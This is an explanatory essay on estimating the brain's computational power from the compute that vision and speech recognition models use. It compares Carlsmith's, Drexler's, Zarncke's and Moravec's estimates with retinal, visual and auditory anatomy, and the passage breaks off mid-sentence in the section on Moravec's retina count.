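# Can vision and speech recognition models tell us how much compute biological perception needs?

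## The senses, the models and the unit of comparison

Computers can do some of the tasks of human sight and hearing, such as naming the objects in a photograph and turning recorded speech into text. Engineers can count the arithmetic operations a program needs for such a task. Because nobody can measure the brain's computation in the same way, some researchers have used the program's count as a guide to how much computation the brain needs.

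When a person dictates to a phone, automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns the recorded speech into text. The phone's processor performs a countable number of operations for each second of sound. Suppose the text is about as accurate as what a careful human listener would type. Whether we can then use the number of operations to estimate how much compute the brain needs for hearing depends on how much of hearing the software has done, and on what we mean by "compute".

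Interest in the question comes mainly from people who forecast artificial intelligence. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) recounts that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil based well-known forecasts on when affordable hardware would match the brain. Carlsmith wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted estimates of the brain's computational power for its own forecasts of when developers could afford to train systems with human-level abilities.

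### From the eye to the visual cortex

Light entering the eye falls on the retina, a sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eyeball. According to *Early Vision*, a Princeton lecture by Pillow (2025), the retina has about 90 million rods, the receptors for dim light, and 4 to 5 million cones, which work in daylight and make colour vision possible. The receptors pass their signals through intermediate cells to the retinal ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve.

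The eye does a good deal of processing before it sends anything to the brain. A typical ganglion cell adds up the light at the centre of a small patch of the image and subtracts the light around it. In Pillow's worked example, the centre has a weight of +5 and the surround a weight of −4. Uniform light of strength 1 over the whole patch produces 5 − 4 = 1 spike (a brief electrical pulse), while the same light on the centre alone produces 5, so the cell's output depends more on contrast than on brightness. Multiplying inputs by weights and adding the products is also the basic operation of an artificial neural network, which is part of why it is tempting to compare such networks with the retina.

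The optic nerve has far fewer fibres than the retina has receptors. Estimates of the number of fibres are 1 million (Pillow), 1.2 million (Costello, 2013, *The Afferent Visual Pathway*) and 1.5 million for each eye (the reference list *Useful numbers*). *Useful numbers* gives 125 receptors for every ganglion cell over the whole retina, but three ganglion cells for every receptor in the fovea, the small pit where vision is sharpest.

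About half of the fibres cross to the other side of the head, so each half of the brain receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field. The fibres end in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), part of the thalamus, deep in the brain. *Stereological study of the neuronal number and volume of 38 brain subdivisions* found about 1.4 million neurons there. Costello notes that the visual cortex sends connections back to the LGN, which filters the signals it passes on according to what the animal is doing.

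Signals next reach the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head, where most cells respond best to a bar or edge at a particular angle. V1 has far more neurons than the LGN, but sources disagree on how many more. BioNumbers' *Average number of neurons in the primary visual cortex in one hemisphere* gives 140 million, with a range of 90 to 200 million. Pillow gives 200 million and Costello 350 million. Stevens (2001), who compared primate species, estimated 356 V1 neurons for each LGN neuron in humans, whereas dividing the BioNumbers count by 1.4 million LGN neurons gives about 100. Any argument that relies on these counts is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three.

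V1's cells also cover the visual field very unevenly. According to Costello, the central 10 degrees take up about 60% of V1.

Beyond V1, anatomists distinguish two main pathways. The ventral stream runs forward through areas V2 and V4 into the inferior temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, and neuroscientists associate it mainly with recognising things. The dorsal stream runs upward into the parietal lobe and has more to do with motion, space and action. The two streams exchange signals, so their functions are only partly separate.

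### From the ear to the auditory cortex

Sound reaches the inner ear as vibration and enters the cochlea, a coiled tube filled with fluid. *Other Sensory Domains (Audition, Somatosensation, etc)*, a Stanford lecture (Yamins, 2026), describes how the cochlea sorts sound by frequency before the signal reaches the brain. A membrane runs the length of the coil, and a tone of a given frequency moves only part of it. The hair cells on that part bend and release a chemical signal onto fibres of the auditory nerve, so each fibre carries a narrow band of frequencies.

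The ear has far fewer sensory and nerve cells than the eye. According to *Mechanisms of sensorineural cell damage, death and survival in the cochlea*, a human cochlea has about 3,500 inner hair cells, which drive the nerve, and about 12,000 outer hair cells, which amplify the membrane's motion. The same review gives a figure of about 35,000 for the nerve cells that carry the signal inward from each ear, and *The cochlear apex demystified* cites a range of 30,000 to 35,000.

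Hearing has more stations below the cortex than sight does. Parker and Sweet (2018), in *Stereological Assessments of Neuronal Pathology in Auditory Cortex in Schizophrenia*, trace the route through the cochlear nucleus and superior olive in the brainstem, then the inferior colliculus in the midbrain, then the medial geniculate nucleus in the thalamus. Cells in the midbrain already respond to how quickly the loudness of a frequency band rises and falls, as Yamins points out, so these stations do part of the analysis. Human cell counts for these stations are scarce. *Immunocytochemical profiles of inferior colliculus neurons in the rat* gives a figure of about 400,000 neurons for the human inferior colliculus, based on a single five-month-old infant. The rat inferior colliculus has about 350,000 neurons, several times as many as all the auditory stations below it combined.

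The signal goes from the thalamus to the primary auditory cortex, in a fold on the upper side of the temporal lobe, and then to the auditory association cortex next to it, which sends connections back. *An FPGA-Based Massively Parallel Neuromorphic Cortex Simulator*, a paper on computer hardware, repeats an older, rough estimate that the primary area has about 100 million neurons.

The eye has about 6,000 times as many receptors as the ear, and the optic nerve has 30 to 40 times as many fibres as the auditory nerve, yet the primary visual and auditory areas of the cortex are roughly similar in size. The amount of incoming data is therefore a poor guide to the amount of cortex that processes it. Neither area is a large part of the brain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports 86 billion neurons in the whole brain and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Using the BioNumbers count for both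 hemispheres, V1 contains less than 2% of the cortex's neurons.

### What the models take in and put out

The artificial systems in this comparison are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic governed by adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, engineers run it on an example, score its output with a formula called the training objective, adjust every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeat this many times. Two networks with nearly the same internal design can do quite different things if engineers train them on different objectives.

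An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, commonly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. It outputs a score for each category on a fixed list, often of a thousand. Its builders train it on pictures that people have labelled, with an objective that rewards a high score for the right label. Many classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. In the example by Yamins and colleagues that Pillow reproduces in his lecture, each layer filters its input, applies a threshold, pools neighbouring values, normalises the result and passes it on.

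Self-supervised vision models take in the same kind of picture but are trained without labels. One common objective is to produce similar outputs for two different crops of the same photograph. Another is to fill in blanked-out patches. The output is a long list of numbers describing the picture or each part of it, and getting a category name requires training a small additional layer.

A video model takes in a stack of frames. Sixteen frames at the size above contain about 2.4 million numbers, so the compute needed rises quickly with the length of the clip. Some developers train video models to name the action in a clip, and these models output an action label. Others train them to predict hidden portions of a clip from the visible ones, and these models output a set of numbers that describe the clip.

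An ASR system turns a recording into text, usually by first converting it into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy each frequency band holds at each moment. Developers train the system on recordings paired with transcripts, often after a stage in which the network learns from unlabelled audio by predicting hidden stretches. Yamins describes a more limited network, developed with Alex Kell and Josh McDermott, which only has to identify which of 600 words occurs in a clip with music, babble or other noise in the background, a task where random guessing would be right 0.17% of the time.

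None of these systems corresponds exactly to one part of the anatomy. A camera does the job of the rods and cones, so a classifier's arithmetic has to cover what the rest of the retina, the LGN and the cortex contribute to naming an object. A spectrogram does roughly the job of the cochlea, so a count of operations that starts after the spectrogram leaves the cochlea out. An ASR system also has to spell and choose between words that sound alike, which takes knowledge of language as well as hearing.

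### Counting operations

The usual unit for the comparison is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

The simplest layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Each output requires 1,000 multiplications and about as many additions, so the layer takes about 2 million FLOP.

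A convolutional layer works differently. Suppose that it slides 64 filters over the 224 by 224 colour picture, and that each filter covers a square of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, which makes 27 weights. At one position a filter needs 27 multiplications and 27 additions, counting the constant that it adds at the end, or 54 FLOP. With the edges of the picture padded there are 224 × 224 = 50,176 positions. The layer therefore costs

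54 × 50,176 × 64 ≈ 173 million FLOP,

although it has only 1,728 filter weights. The expense comes from using the same few weights again at every position. The cortex appears to have no such economy. Pillow, following the physiologist David Hubel, describes V1 as made up of blocks about a millimetre across, each with all the machinery for one small part of the visual field. Where a program reuses a filter, the brain has built another copy.

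Inference compute is the number of operations needed to run a trained model on an input, across all its layers. Carlsmith gives about 10 billion FLOP per picture for ResNet-152, a 152-layer image classifier from 2015. That is nearly sixty times as many operations as the single layer above needs. The model would need 100 billion FLOP/s to process ten pictures a second. Published figures are not always directly comparable, because some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total.

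Training compute is the number of operations used to produce the trained model. For ResNet-152, Carlsmith gives about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times the compute needed to classify one picture. Training takes so much more because it runs the network on more than a million pictures, dozens of times over, and each run also includes a backward pass that calculates how to adjust the weights. The developer trains the model once, and the operations a phone later performs to transcribe speech are all inference.

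A FLOP count leaves out much of what makes a computer useful. A processor sits idle if the numbers it needs are not in memory or arrive too slowly. Carlsmith cites a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its connections and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step instead. Carlsmith assumes adequate memory and communication, so we cannot tell from his figures alone whether a particular machine would do the job. He claims only that a computer with so many operations per second could turn the same inputs into the same outputs as the brain, not that neurons perform anything like a FLOP.

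### Three meanings of "the compute needed"

Carlsmith uses a bridge analogy to explain what such a number can mean. Someone wants to build a brick bridge over a river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. A bridge made of 100,000 bricks already stands there, so 100,000 are enough. The minimum is therefore 100,000 or fewer, but one bridge doesn't show how many fewer, since a better engineer might need only half as many.

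Now suppose that the old bridge is steel. We can still ask how many bricks would be needed to carry the same traffic. But the question of how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to has no clear answer until someone says what the two should have in common. Carlsmith finds the same problem with the FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain. The phrase might mean the operations needed to do everything the brain does, by any method. It might mean the operations needed to do it in a brain-like way, in which case someone has to decide how brain-like the method must be. Or it might mean the operations needed by a system that engineers could realistically find and train.

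Carlsmith looks for an amount of compute that is enough, partly because sufficiency is easier to show than necessity. Paul Christiano, then a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, told him that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are probably close to the most efficient possible and use most of the brain's resources. If so, facts about the brain would also be evidence about the minimum compute needed. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

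If the program on the phone transcribes speech as well as a person, its inference compute is enough for transcription. That amount is not necessarily the minimum, since a more efficient program could match its accuracy and lower the known sufficient amount without any change in the auditory cortex. It also doesn't measure what the cortex does. Estimating the brain's compute from the phone's requires further assumptions about what the auditory cortex does while a person listens and how the rest of the brain compares with it.

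## The argument from a sensory model to a whole brain

Carlsmith calls this kind of reasoning the functional method. The estimator picks an artificial system that does the job of one part of the brain, counts the operations the system needs, and scales up by that part's share of the brain. As a formula,

brain compute = C / f,

where C is the model's running cost in FLOP/s and f is the fraction of the brain that does the same job. If speech software needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and the part of the brain that does the same work is 1% of the whole, the estimate for the brain is 10¹⁰ / 0.01 = 10¹² FLOP/s.

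The compute that speech recognition software uses can be measured in operations per second of audio. A single image has no duration, so estimates based on image recognition also have to assume a number of images per second. All the image-based estimates below assume ten. Won Mok Shim, a neuroscientist Carlsmith interviewed, told him that the field broadly agrees on about this rate for human recognition.

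### Four premises and how they fail

The formula gives the right answer only if four premises hold. The parity premise is that the model does the task as well as a person. The coverage premise is that the task is all, or nearly all, of what the brain region does. The share premise is that the region accounts for a known fraction of the brain's computation. The uniformity premise is that the rest of the brain needs compute in proportion to its size.

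Suppose that the speech software makes more mistakes than a person in a noisy room, and that a version as good as a person everywhere would need ten times as much compute. Parity then fails, C should have been 10¹¹, and the estimate of 10¹² is ten times too low. A model that outperforms people, or matches them inefficiently, makes the estimate too high.

A model usually does only part of the work of the brain region it is compared with, which makes the estimate too low. The auditory cortex, for example, handles music, voices and the location of sounds as well as speech. If transcription is only a fifth of its work, the region needs five times the software's compute, and the estimate for the whole brain rises by the same factor. But a model may also do work that the brain does elsewhere. Speech software has to spell, for example, and counting the compute for spelling as part of the auditory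 cortex's work makes the estimate too high.

The estimate divides by f, the region's share of the brain, so underestimating f makes the whole-brain figure too high. If the region is 3% of the brain but the estimate uses 1%, the result is three times too high. The uniformity assumption fails if the rest of the brain does more or less computing for its size than the region does. If an average cubic centimetre of brain needs half as much compute as one of auditory cortex, the estimate is twice what it should be.

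These corrections fit into one expression:

brain compute = (C × r × u) / (k × f)

Here r is the factor by which the model's compute must change for the model to match a person, and k is the fraction of the region's work that the model does. The factor u is the average compute per unit of size over the whole brain, divided by the same quantity for the region. When the premises hold, r, k and u all equal 1 and the expression reduces to C / f.

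Errors in r, u, k and f multiply. If each could be wrong by a factor of three, the answer would be wrong by a factor of 81 if all the errors pushed it in the same direction, and typically by a factor of about nine if they were independent.

### Kurzweil's and Drexler's estimates

Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain in 1988, and Kurzweil made a similar calculation from hearing in 2005. Kurzweil used the work of Lloyd Watts, whose group had written software that simulates regions of the human auditory system. According to Carlsmith's summary, the software needed 10¹¹ calculations per second to locate sounds as well as a person does, and the corresponding tissue was 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Watts set out to simulate the biology, so a program written only to locate sounds might need fewer operations, which would lower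 the estimate.

Eric Drexler applied the method to neural networks in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2019. He asked whether a machine capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, already had more computing capacity than a brain.

Drexler compares fractions of the machine and the brain instead of comparing synapses directly with arithmetic. He calculates the fraction of the machine that a given model would occupy, C / 10¹⁵. He then estimates f, the fraction of the brain's current activity that a neural system would need for the same task, leaving out the formation of long-term memories. Dividing the brain's fraction by the machine's gives R, the number of brains the machine is equivalent to. Since R = f / (C / 10¹⁵), one brain is equivalent to 10¹⁵ / R = C / f, which is the formula above. His f is the fraction needed for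 the task rather than the fraction the region makes up, so it combines the share premise with a guess about coverage.

Drexler's image example uses Inception, a Google classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten pictures a second. He takes the visual cortex to be more than 10% of the brain and supposes that Inception's task would occupy about 1% of the visual cortex. This gives an f of 0.1% and an estimate of 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. For translation, he estimates that Google's neural translation system needs 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate one sentence a second. He thinks people may use as much as 1% of their brain activity on the vocabulary, syntax and idiom of a translation, apart from any broader understanding, which again gives 10¹³ FLOP/s for the brain.

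The speech example gives the lowest figure. Drexler estimates that Deep Speech 2, Baidu's speech recognition system, uses about 10⁹ FLOP/s. He assumes that the relevant auditory and language cortex is at least 1% of the brain and that transcription uses a tenth of that cortex. Transcription would then use 0.1% of the brain, which gives an estimate of 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain.

We can check the cost of Deep Speech 2 roughly from its design. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, compared networks with 35 to 38 million weights. Such a network uses nearly every weight once in each time step, for one multiplication and one addition. It needs at least one step for each letter it outputs, and the English speech in their training data averages 14.1 characters a second. The minimum for 38 million weights is therefore

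38 million × 2 × 14.1 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ FLOP/s.

A working system takes more steps than this minimum, so Drexler's figure is probably somewhat low.

A FLOP count also doesn't show that the system's accuracy comes partly from stored data. Amodei and colleagues combined the network with a table of about 850 million short word sequences, which helps it choose likely phrases. With the table, the word error rate of one nine-layer network fell from 14.9% to 9.5%. Looking up entries takes memory but hardly any FLOP.

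Drexler does not need exact figures for his conclusion. If transcription takes the brain as much compute as it takes Deep Speech 2, the brain could exceed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s only if transcription used less than a millionth of its activity. A millionth of the brain is about 86,000 neurons, and the primary auditory cortex has something like 100 million. For Inception, the fraction would have to be below a hundred-thousandth, or 860,000 neurons, fewer than the LGN has. Drexler reasonably considers such small fractions implausible.

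The argument is much weaker if Deep Speech 2 does not match human listeners. If software as reliable as a human listener needed a thousand times the compute of Deep Speech 2, the limit would be a thousandth of the brain, which is the fraction Drexler assigns to the task. The estimate for the whole brain would then be 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same as his machine.

Drexler also points out that his three examples agree fairly well with one another and with Moravec's estimate from the retina. He chose all three fractions himself, as round numbers, and the estimates agree partly because he set two at 0.1% and the other at 1%. Agreement between different senses and skills would be good evidence for uniformity if somebody had measured each fraction separately.

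### Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex

Carlsmith starts from almost the same FLOP/s figure as Drexler's image example. He uses EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier designed to use few operations. It needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the model's top five predictions include the right label about 95% of the time. One person who tried the same test scored 94.9%.

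Carlsmith doubts that this score amounts to human-level vision, so he estimates how much more compute a fully human-level classifier would need. He uses three values of this factor, which is r in the expression above:

- A factor of 10 allows for the size of the input. A typical classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers, while the optic nerve has about a million fibres.
- A factor of 100 is roughly the extra cost of BiT-L, a larger classifier that copes better with unfamiliar photographs. Its developers tested it on ObjectNet, a set of real-world pictures on which earlier systems' performance had dropped by 40–45%.
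- A factor of 1,000 allows for further improvement beyond BiT-L. Carlsmith admits that he pulled this number "out of thin air", and he does not regard it as an upper limit.

Carlsmith also needs the fraction of the visual cortex's work that resembles image classification. One possible guide is the share of neural activity that a classifier can predict. In a study of monkeys, about half of the recorded V1 neurons responded to pictures consistently enough to analyse. The picture explained about 28% of the variation in those neurons' activity, and networks trained to recognise objects could account for about half of that. Multiplying the three figures (½ × 28% × ½) gives 7% of V1's activity. Carlsmith did not explore this approach far, and his final values for the fraction range from 1% of V1 to 10% of the whole visual cortex.

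Finally, Carlsmith estimates that V1 has 300 million to 3 billion neurons, or 0.3–3% of the brain's total, and that the whole visual cortex has 1 to 10 billion, or 1–10%. His upper figure for V1 is far above the human counts because recent chimpanzee counts were high. One study found 675 million neurons in chimpanzee V1, and another found 737 million in a single hemisphere. The human cortex is larger, so he suspects that the older human counts could be too low by up to a factor of ten.

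His low estimate uses a factor of 10 and 10% of the visual cortex, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The middle estimate uses a factor of 100 and 1% of the visual cortex, which gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The high estimate uses a factor of 1,000 and 1% of V1, which gives 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The difference from Drexler's estimate comes entirely from the adjustments. Drexler makes no allowance for robustness, and he argues that the fraction of the brain that does this sort of early visual processing can hardly be less than 0.1%. In Carlsmith's high estimate, the fraction is between 0.003% and 0.03%. No measurement shows which is closer to the truth, because the brain has no separate region that only classifies pictures.

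The estimate also depends on the choice of task. EfficientDet-D7, which locates several objects in one picture, needs about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per picture, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. Starting from object detection would therefore raise the estimate considerably, unless the estimator also decided that detection makes up more of the visual cortex's work.

### Zarncke's estimate from a larger classifier

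In the blog post *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, Zarncke makes no adjustments for parity or coverage and uses a model that needs much more compute, CoAtNet-7. It is the largest of a family of Google classifiers that combine convolution with attention, an operation that lets distant parts of a picture affect one another. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2021) report in *CoAtNet* that it needs 2.6 × 10¹² operations for a 512-by-512-pixel picture and that its top-ranked label is correct for 90.88% of ImageNet pictures.

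Zarncke compares this model with V1 alone, which he gives 280 million neurons out of 86 billion, or about 0.3%. The calculation is

(86 billion / 280 million) × 2.6 × 10¹² × 10 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Zarncke concedes in the same post that image models do not do everything the visual cortex does, but we can still use his figures to test the other premises.

Zarncke's estimate should probably be twice as high, because machine-vision researchers count a multiplication and its addition as one operation. Another model in the comparison by Dai and colleagues, ViT-L/16, has 304 million weights and divides a 384-pixel-square picture into 576 patches. Using each weight once for each patch takes 175 billion multiplications and about as many additions, but the comparison lists only 190.7 billion operations, so each one must include both a multiplication and its addition. Counting them separately doubles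 CoAtNet-7's operation count and raises Zarncke's estimate to 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The calculations below use his published figure.

The choice of model makes a larger difference. ViT-G/14 and CoAtNet-6 both score 90.45%, but ViT-G/14 needs 5.2 × 10¹² operations per picture and CoAtNet-6 needs 1.5 × 10¹². Zarncke's formula converts these figures into whole-brain estimates of 1.6 × 10¹⁶ and 5 × 10¹⁵. CoAtNet-4, which scores 89.11%, needs a seventh of CoAtNet-7's compute and gives an estimate of about 10¹⁵. CoAtNet-0, the smallest of the family, scores 81.6% and gives about 10¹³.

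V1 is the same in each of these calculations. An estimator would need to know which model performs as well as a person, and that can't be determined from the scores. The human score of 94.9% allowed five guesses, while these models get only one. The last couple of percentage points may also depend more on how people labelled ImageNet than on visual ability.

The table shows the published estimates, with the adjustments for parity included in the running cost.

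| Estimate | Running cost (FLOP/s) | Fraction of the brain | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, locating sounds | 10¹¹ (calculations) | 0.1% | 10¹⁴ (calculations) |
| Drexler, speech | 10⁹ | 0.1% | 10¹² |
| Drexler, images | 10¹⁰ | 0.1% | 10¹³ |
| Drexler, translation | 10¹¹ | 1% | 10¹³ |
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹¹ | 0.1–1% | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith, middle | 10¹² | 0.01–0.1% | 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ |
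| Carlsmith, high | 10¹³ | 0.003–0.03% | 3 × 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Zarncke, images | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 0.3% | 8 × 10¹⁵ |

### How the answer changes with the share

Nobody can directly measure what fraction of the brain's computation takes place in V1. Researchers estimate it from V1's share of something they can measure, such as neurons, volume or energy use, and these shares differ.

Zarncke lists V1's volume as 11 cubic centimetres, or about 1% of the brain. Scaling up by volume instead of neuron count lowers the estimate from 8 × 10¹⁵ to 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. He also lists V1's power use as 0.18 watts. The brain uses about 20 watts at most, so V1's share of energy use would also be around 1%.

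Whether V1 is the right region is also debatable. Zarncke chose it to be conservative, leaving out mental processes that image models clearly don't perform. But V1 doesn't recognize objects by itself, since recognition also depends on later areas of the ventral stream. CoAtNet-7 does the whole task, from pixels to category name, so attributing all of its compute to V1 overstates how much V1 uses and raises the estimate.

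The next table keeps CoAtNet-7's running cost of 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and changes only the share.

| Region and measure | Share of the brain | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| V1, neurons (Zarncke) | 0.3% | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| V1, volume (Zarncke) | 1% | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| V1, neurons (Carlsmith's upper figure) | 3% | 9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Whole visual cortex, neurons (Carlsmith) | 1–10% | 2.6 × 10¹⁴–2.6 × 10¹⁵ |
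| Whole visual cortex, volume (Drexler) | about 20% | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 60, although they all use the same model, brain and rate of ten pictures a second. The share premise is more plausible for the lower results, because the whole visual cortex matches the model's task better than V1 does. But the model covers less of what the whole visual cortex does, because that region also handles motion, depth and the guidance of action. Using the larger region therefore means dividing by a smaller k, which raises the estimate again.

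Drexler points out that brain scans show different tasks activating different regions, so a region in use may account for a larger share of the brain's activity at that moment than of its volume. Estimates based on volume leave this out, so they make f too small and the brain's compute too large. Correcting for it would lower every figure in the table, but Drexler doesn't say by how much.

### Neurons, synapses and the cerebellum

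V1's share of the brain's neurons differs so much from its share of the brain's volume mainly because of the cerebellum, which sits at the back of the brain and helps control movement. According to Carlsmith, the cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, roughly 80% of the brain's total, but makes up only about 10% of the brain's mass and volume and uses less than 10% of the brain's energy. The cerebral cortex makes up 82% of the mass. Most of the cerebellum's neurons are granule cells, which are very small and appear to have comparatively few synapses each.

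Scaling up from V1 by neuron count means assuming that a cerebellar granule cell needs as much compute as a V1 neuron. This assigns about 80% of Zarncke's 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to the cerebellum. If computation depends mostly on activity at synapses, an assumption behind many counts of the brain's operations, this share is probably far too large.

We can repeat Zarncke's calculation without the cerebellum. The rest of the brain has about 17 billion neurons, and V1's 280 million are 1.6% of them, which gives 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Adding back the cerebellum in proportion to its mass brings the total to about 1.8 × 10¹⁵. This is close to the 2.6 × 10¹⁵ estimated from volume, so most of the difference between the neuron-count and volume estimates comes from the cerebellum, which has an unusual kind of cell.

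Scaling by volume also has a problem, because neuron density varies across the cortex. In chimpanzees, V1 has 1.2 times as many neurons per unit of tissue as V2, and up to 3.5 times as many as other areas. If compute within the cortex depends on the number of neurons, V1 needs more compute per cubic centimetre than other areas, so scaling up from V1 by volume gives too high a figure.

Carlsmith is sceptical about leaving the cerebellum out of an estimate of the brain's compute. A few people born without one are reported to have normal or only mildly impaired intelligence, but others have serious impairments, and he expects that some tasks, such as neurosurgery or calligraphy, depend heavily on it. Leaving it out would in any case reduce an estimate based on neuron counts by a factor of only five, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

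Even a perfect measure of size would not guarantee uniformity, because the brain handles some tasks far less efficiently than others. In Carlsmith's example, multiplying two 32-bit numbers (about ten digits each) in one's head takes a great deal of brain activity, but a computer does it with one FLOP. An estimate of the brain's compute based on a calculator would therefore be far too low.

He considers vision a fairer test than arithmetic, since recognising food and predators mattered throughout evolution, whereas multiplying large numbers did not. This is a good reason to start from vision, but it also counts against assuming uniformity across the brain. If other parts of the brain do some of their work as inefficiently as people do arithmetic, software could do that work with less compute per unit of tissue, and scaling up from vision would give too high a figure.

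### Comparison with the mechanistic range

The main alternative is the mechanistic method, which counts the brain's neurons, synapses and spikes and adds up the compute needed to simulate them. If a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each synapse receives one spike per second on average, and simulating the effect of one spike at one synapse takes 10 FLOP, the estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

After interviewing more than 30 experts, Carlsmith found it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough to match what the brain can do. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and sees a less than 10% chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

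Later writers have mostly kept using figures of this kind. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) relies on Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, from a published range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, but treats it as a convenient unit rather than the amount of compute that would reproduce a mind.

The range of estimates is far wider if the aim is to simulate the brain in physical detail rather than just match its abilities. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s for emulating a human brain.

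*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) describes Carlsmith's methods as converging on 10¹⁵ to 10²¹, which omits the lower half of his range. 10¹⁵ is close to the middle of his expectations, and 10²¹ is a level he thinks the answer probably won't exceed.

The mechanistic method can overestimate how much compute a system needs, an error that the functional method could in principle correct. Carlsmith imagines applying the mechanistic method to a V100, a computer chip with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high.

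Counting synapses and spikes might overstate the brain's compute in the same way. Brains may use many neurons to represent a single quantity reliably, and one study suggests that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions. An estimate based on what a region achieves would not count this redundancy as computation. But counting synapses and spikes could also give too low a figure if processes inside cells turn out to matter.

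The published functional estimates run from 10¹² to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a little beyond the mechanistic range at both ends. Zarncke's calculation gives a result within the mechanistic range for every share in the table above. This overlap is weak evidence for the estimates, because the functional ones span more than five orders of magnitude and the mechanistic range spans four, so they were very likely to overlap.

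The estimates are also not fully independent. Carlsmith writes that arguments from Dario Amodei, then a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, inspired his section on the visual cortex, and that Drexler's work had inspired part of Amodei's analysis. Amodei also helped develop Deep Speech 2.

Carlsmith takes the visual cortex as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not much too low. To get much above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s from EfficientNet-B2, he has to make the extreme assumption that the model uses only about 0.1% of the compute needed to do 1% of V1's work. The argument is weaker evidence that the range is not too high, because most failures of parity and coverage make a functional estimate too low.

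He trusts the functional method less than the mechanistic one for several reasons. He does not know how much compute it would take to reproduce a region's function fully, including human performance on unfamiliar or misleading pictures. He worries that the retina, whose function is better understood, differs too much from the rest of the brain, and that nobody knows well enough what the visual cortex is doing. The method also works best if each part of the brain has a specialised job, and several of the experts he interviewed thought that view was wrong.

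He is most hesitant about whether the fraction k has a definite value at all. He compares the question with asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The two move loads in such different ways that there may be no correct fraction, so even an answer of "at least a millionth" could be mistaken. If classifiers and the visual cortex differ in this way, choosing k cautiously does not make the estimate safe. The objection is weaker where the model and the tissue demonstrably perform the same steps, and experiments can test whether they do.

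## What has to be reproduced: the retina as a test case

We can use three standards to judge whether a model does the same job as a piece of nervous tissue. The task standard is the loosest and requires only the same result on a task, such as finding the edges in a picture. The signal standard requires the same output signals, so that the next part of the brain receives the spikes it would normally receive. The mechanism standard is the strictest and requires the model to also reproduce what each cell does along the way.

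A model that meets a stricter standard should also meet the looser ones, so meeting the task standard can't require more compute than meeting the signal standard. Existing models may use far more compute than these standards require.

The retina is a good test of how much the choice matters, because it has a clear job and all its output leaves through the optic nerve. Experimenters can also keep a retina working in a dish and control its entire input by shining patterns of light on it (Meister 2025, *The Standard Model of the Retina*).

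### Moravec's count

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, used the task standard. He treated the retina as a detector of edges and movements, with each of a million ganglion cells reporting on its own patch of the image. According to Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. He assumed ten images a second, roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames. The cost of the retina is then

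10⁶ ganglion cells × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second.

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. He also scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

The rate of ten images a second is a little low, since people can still notice a light flickering at up to about 50 flashes a second. A more serious problem is that the retina does much more than detect edges and movements. Carlsmith lists several computations that Moravec left out:

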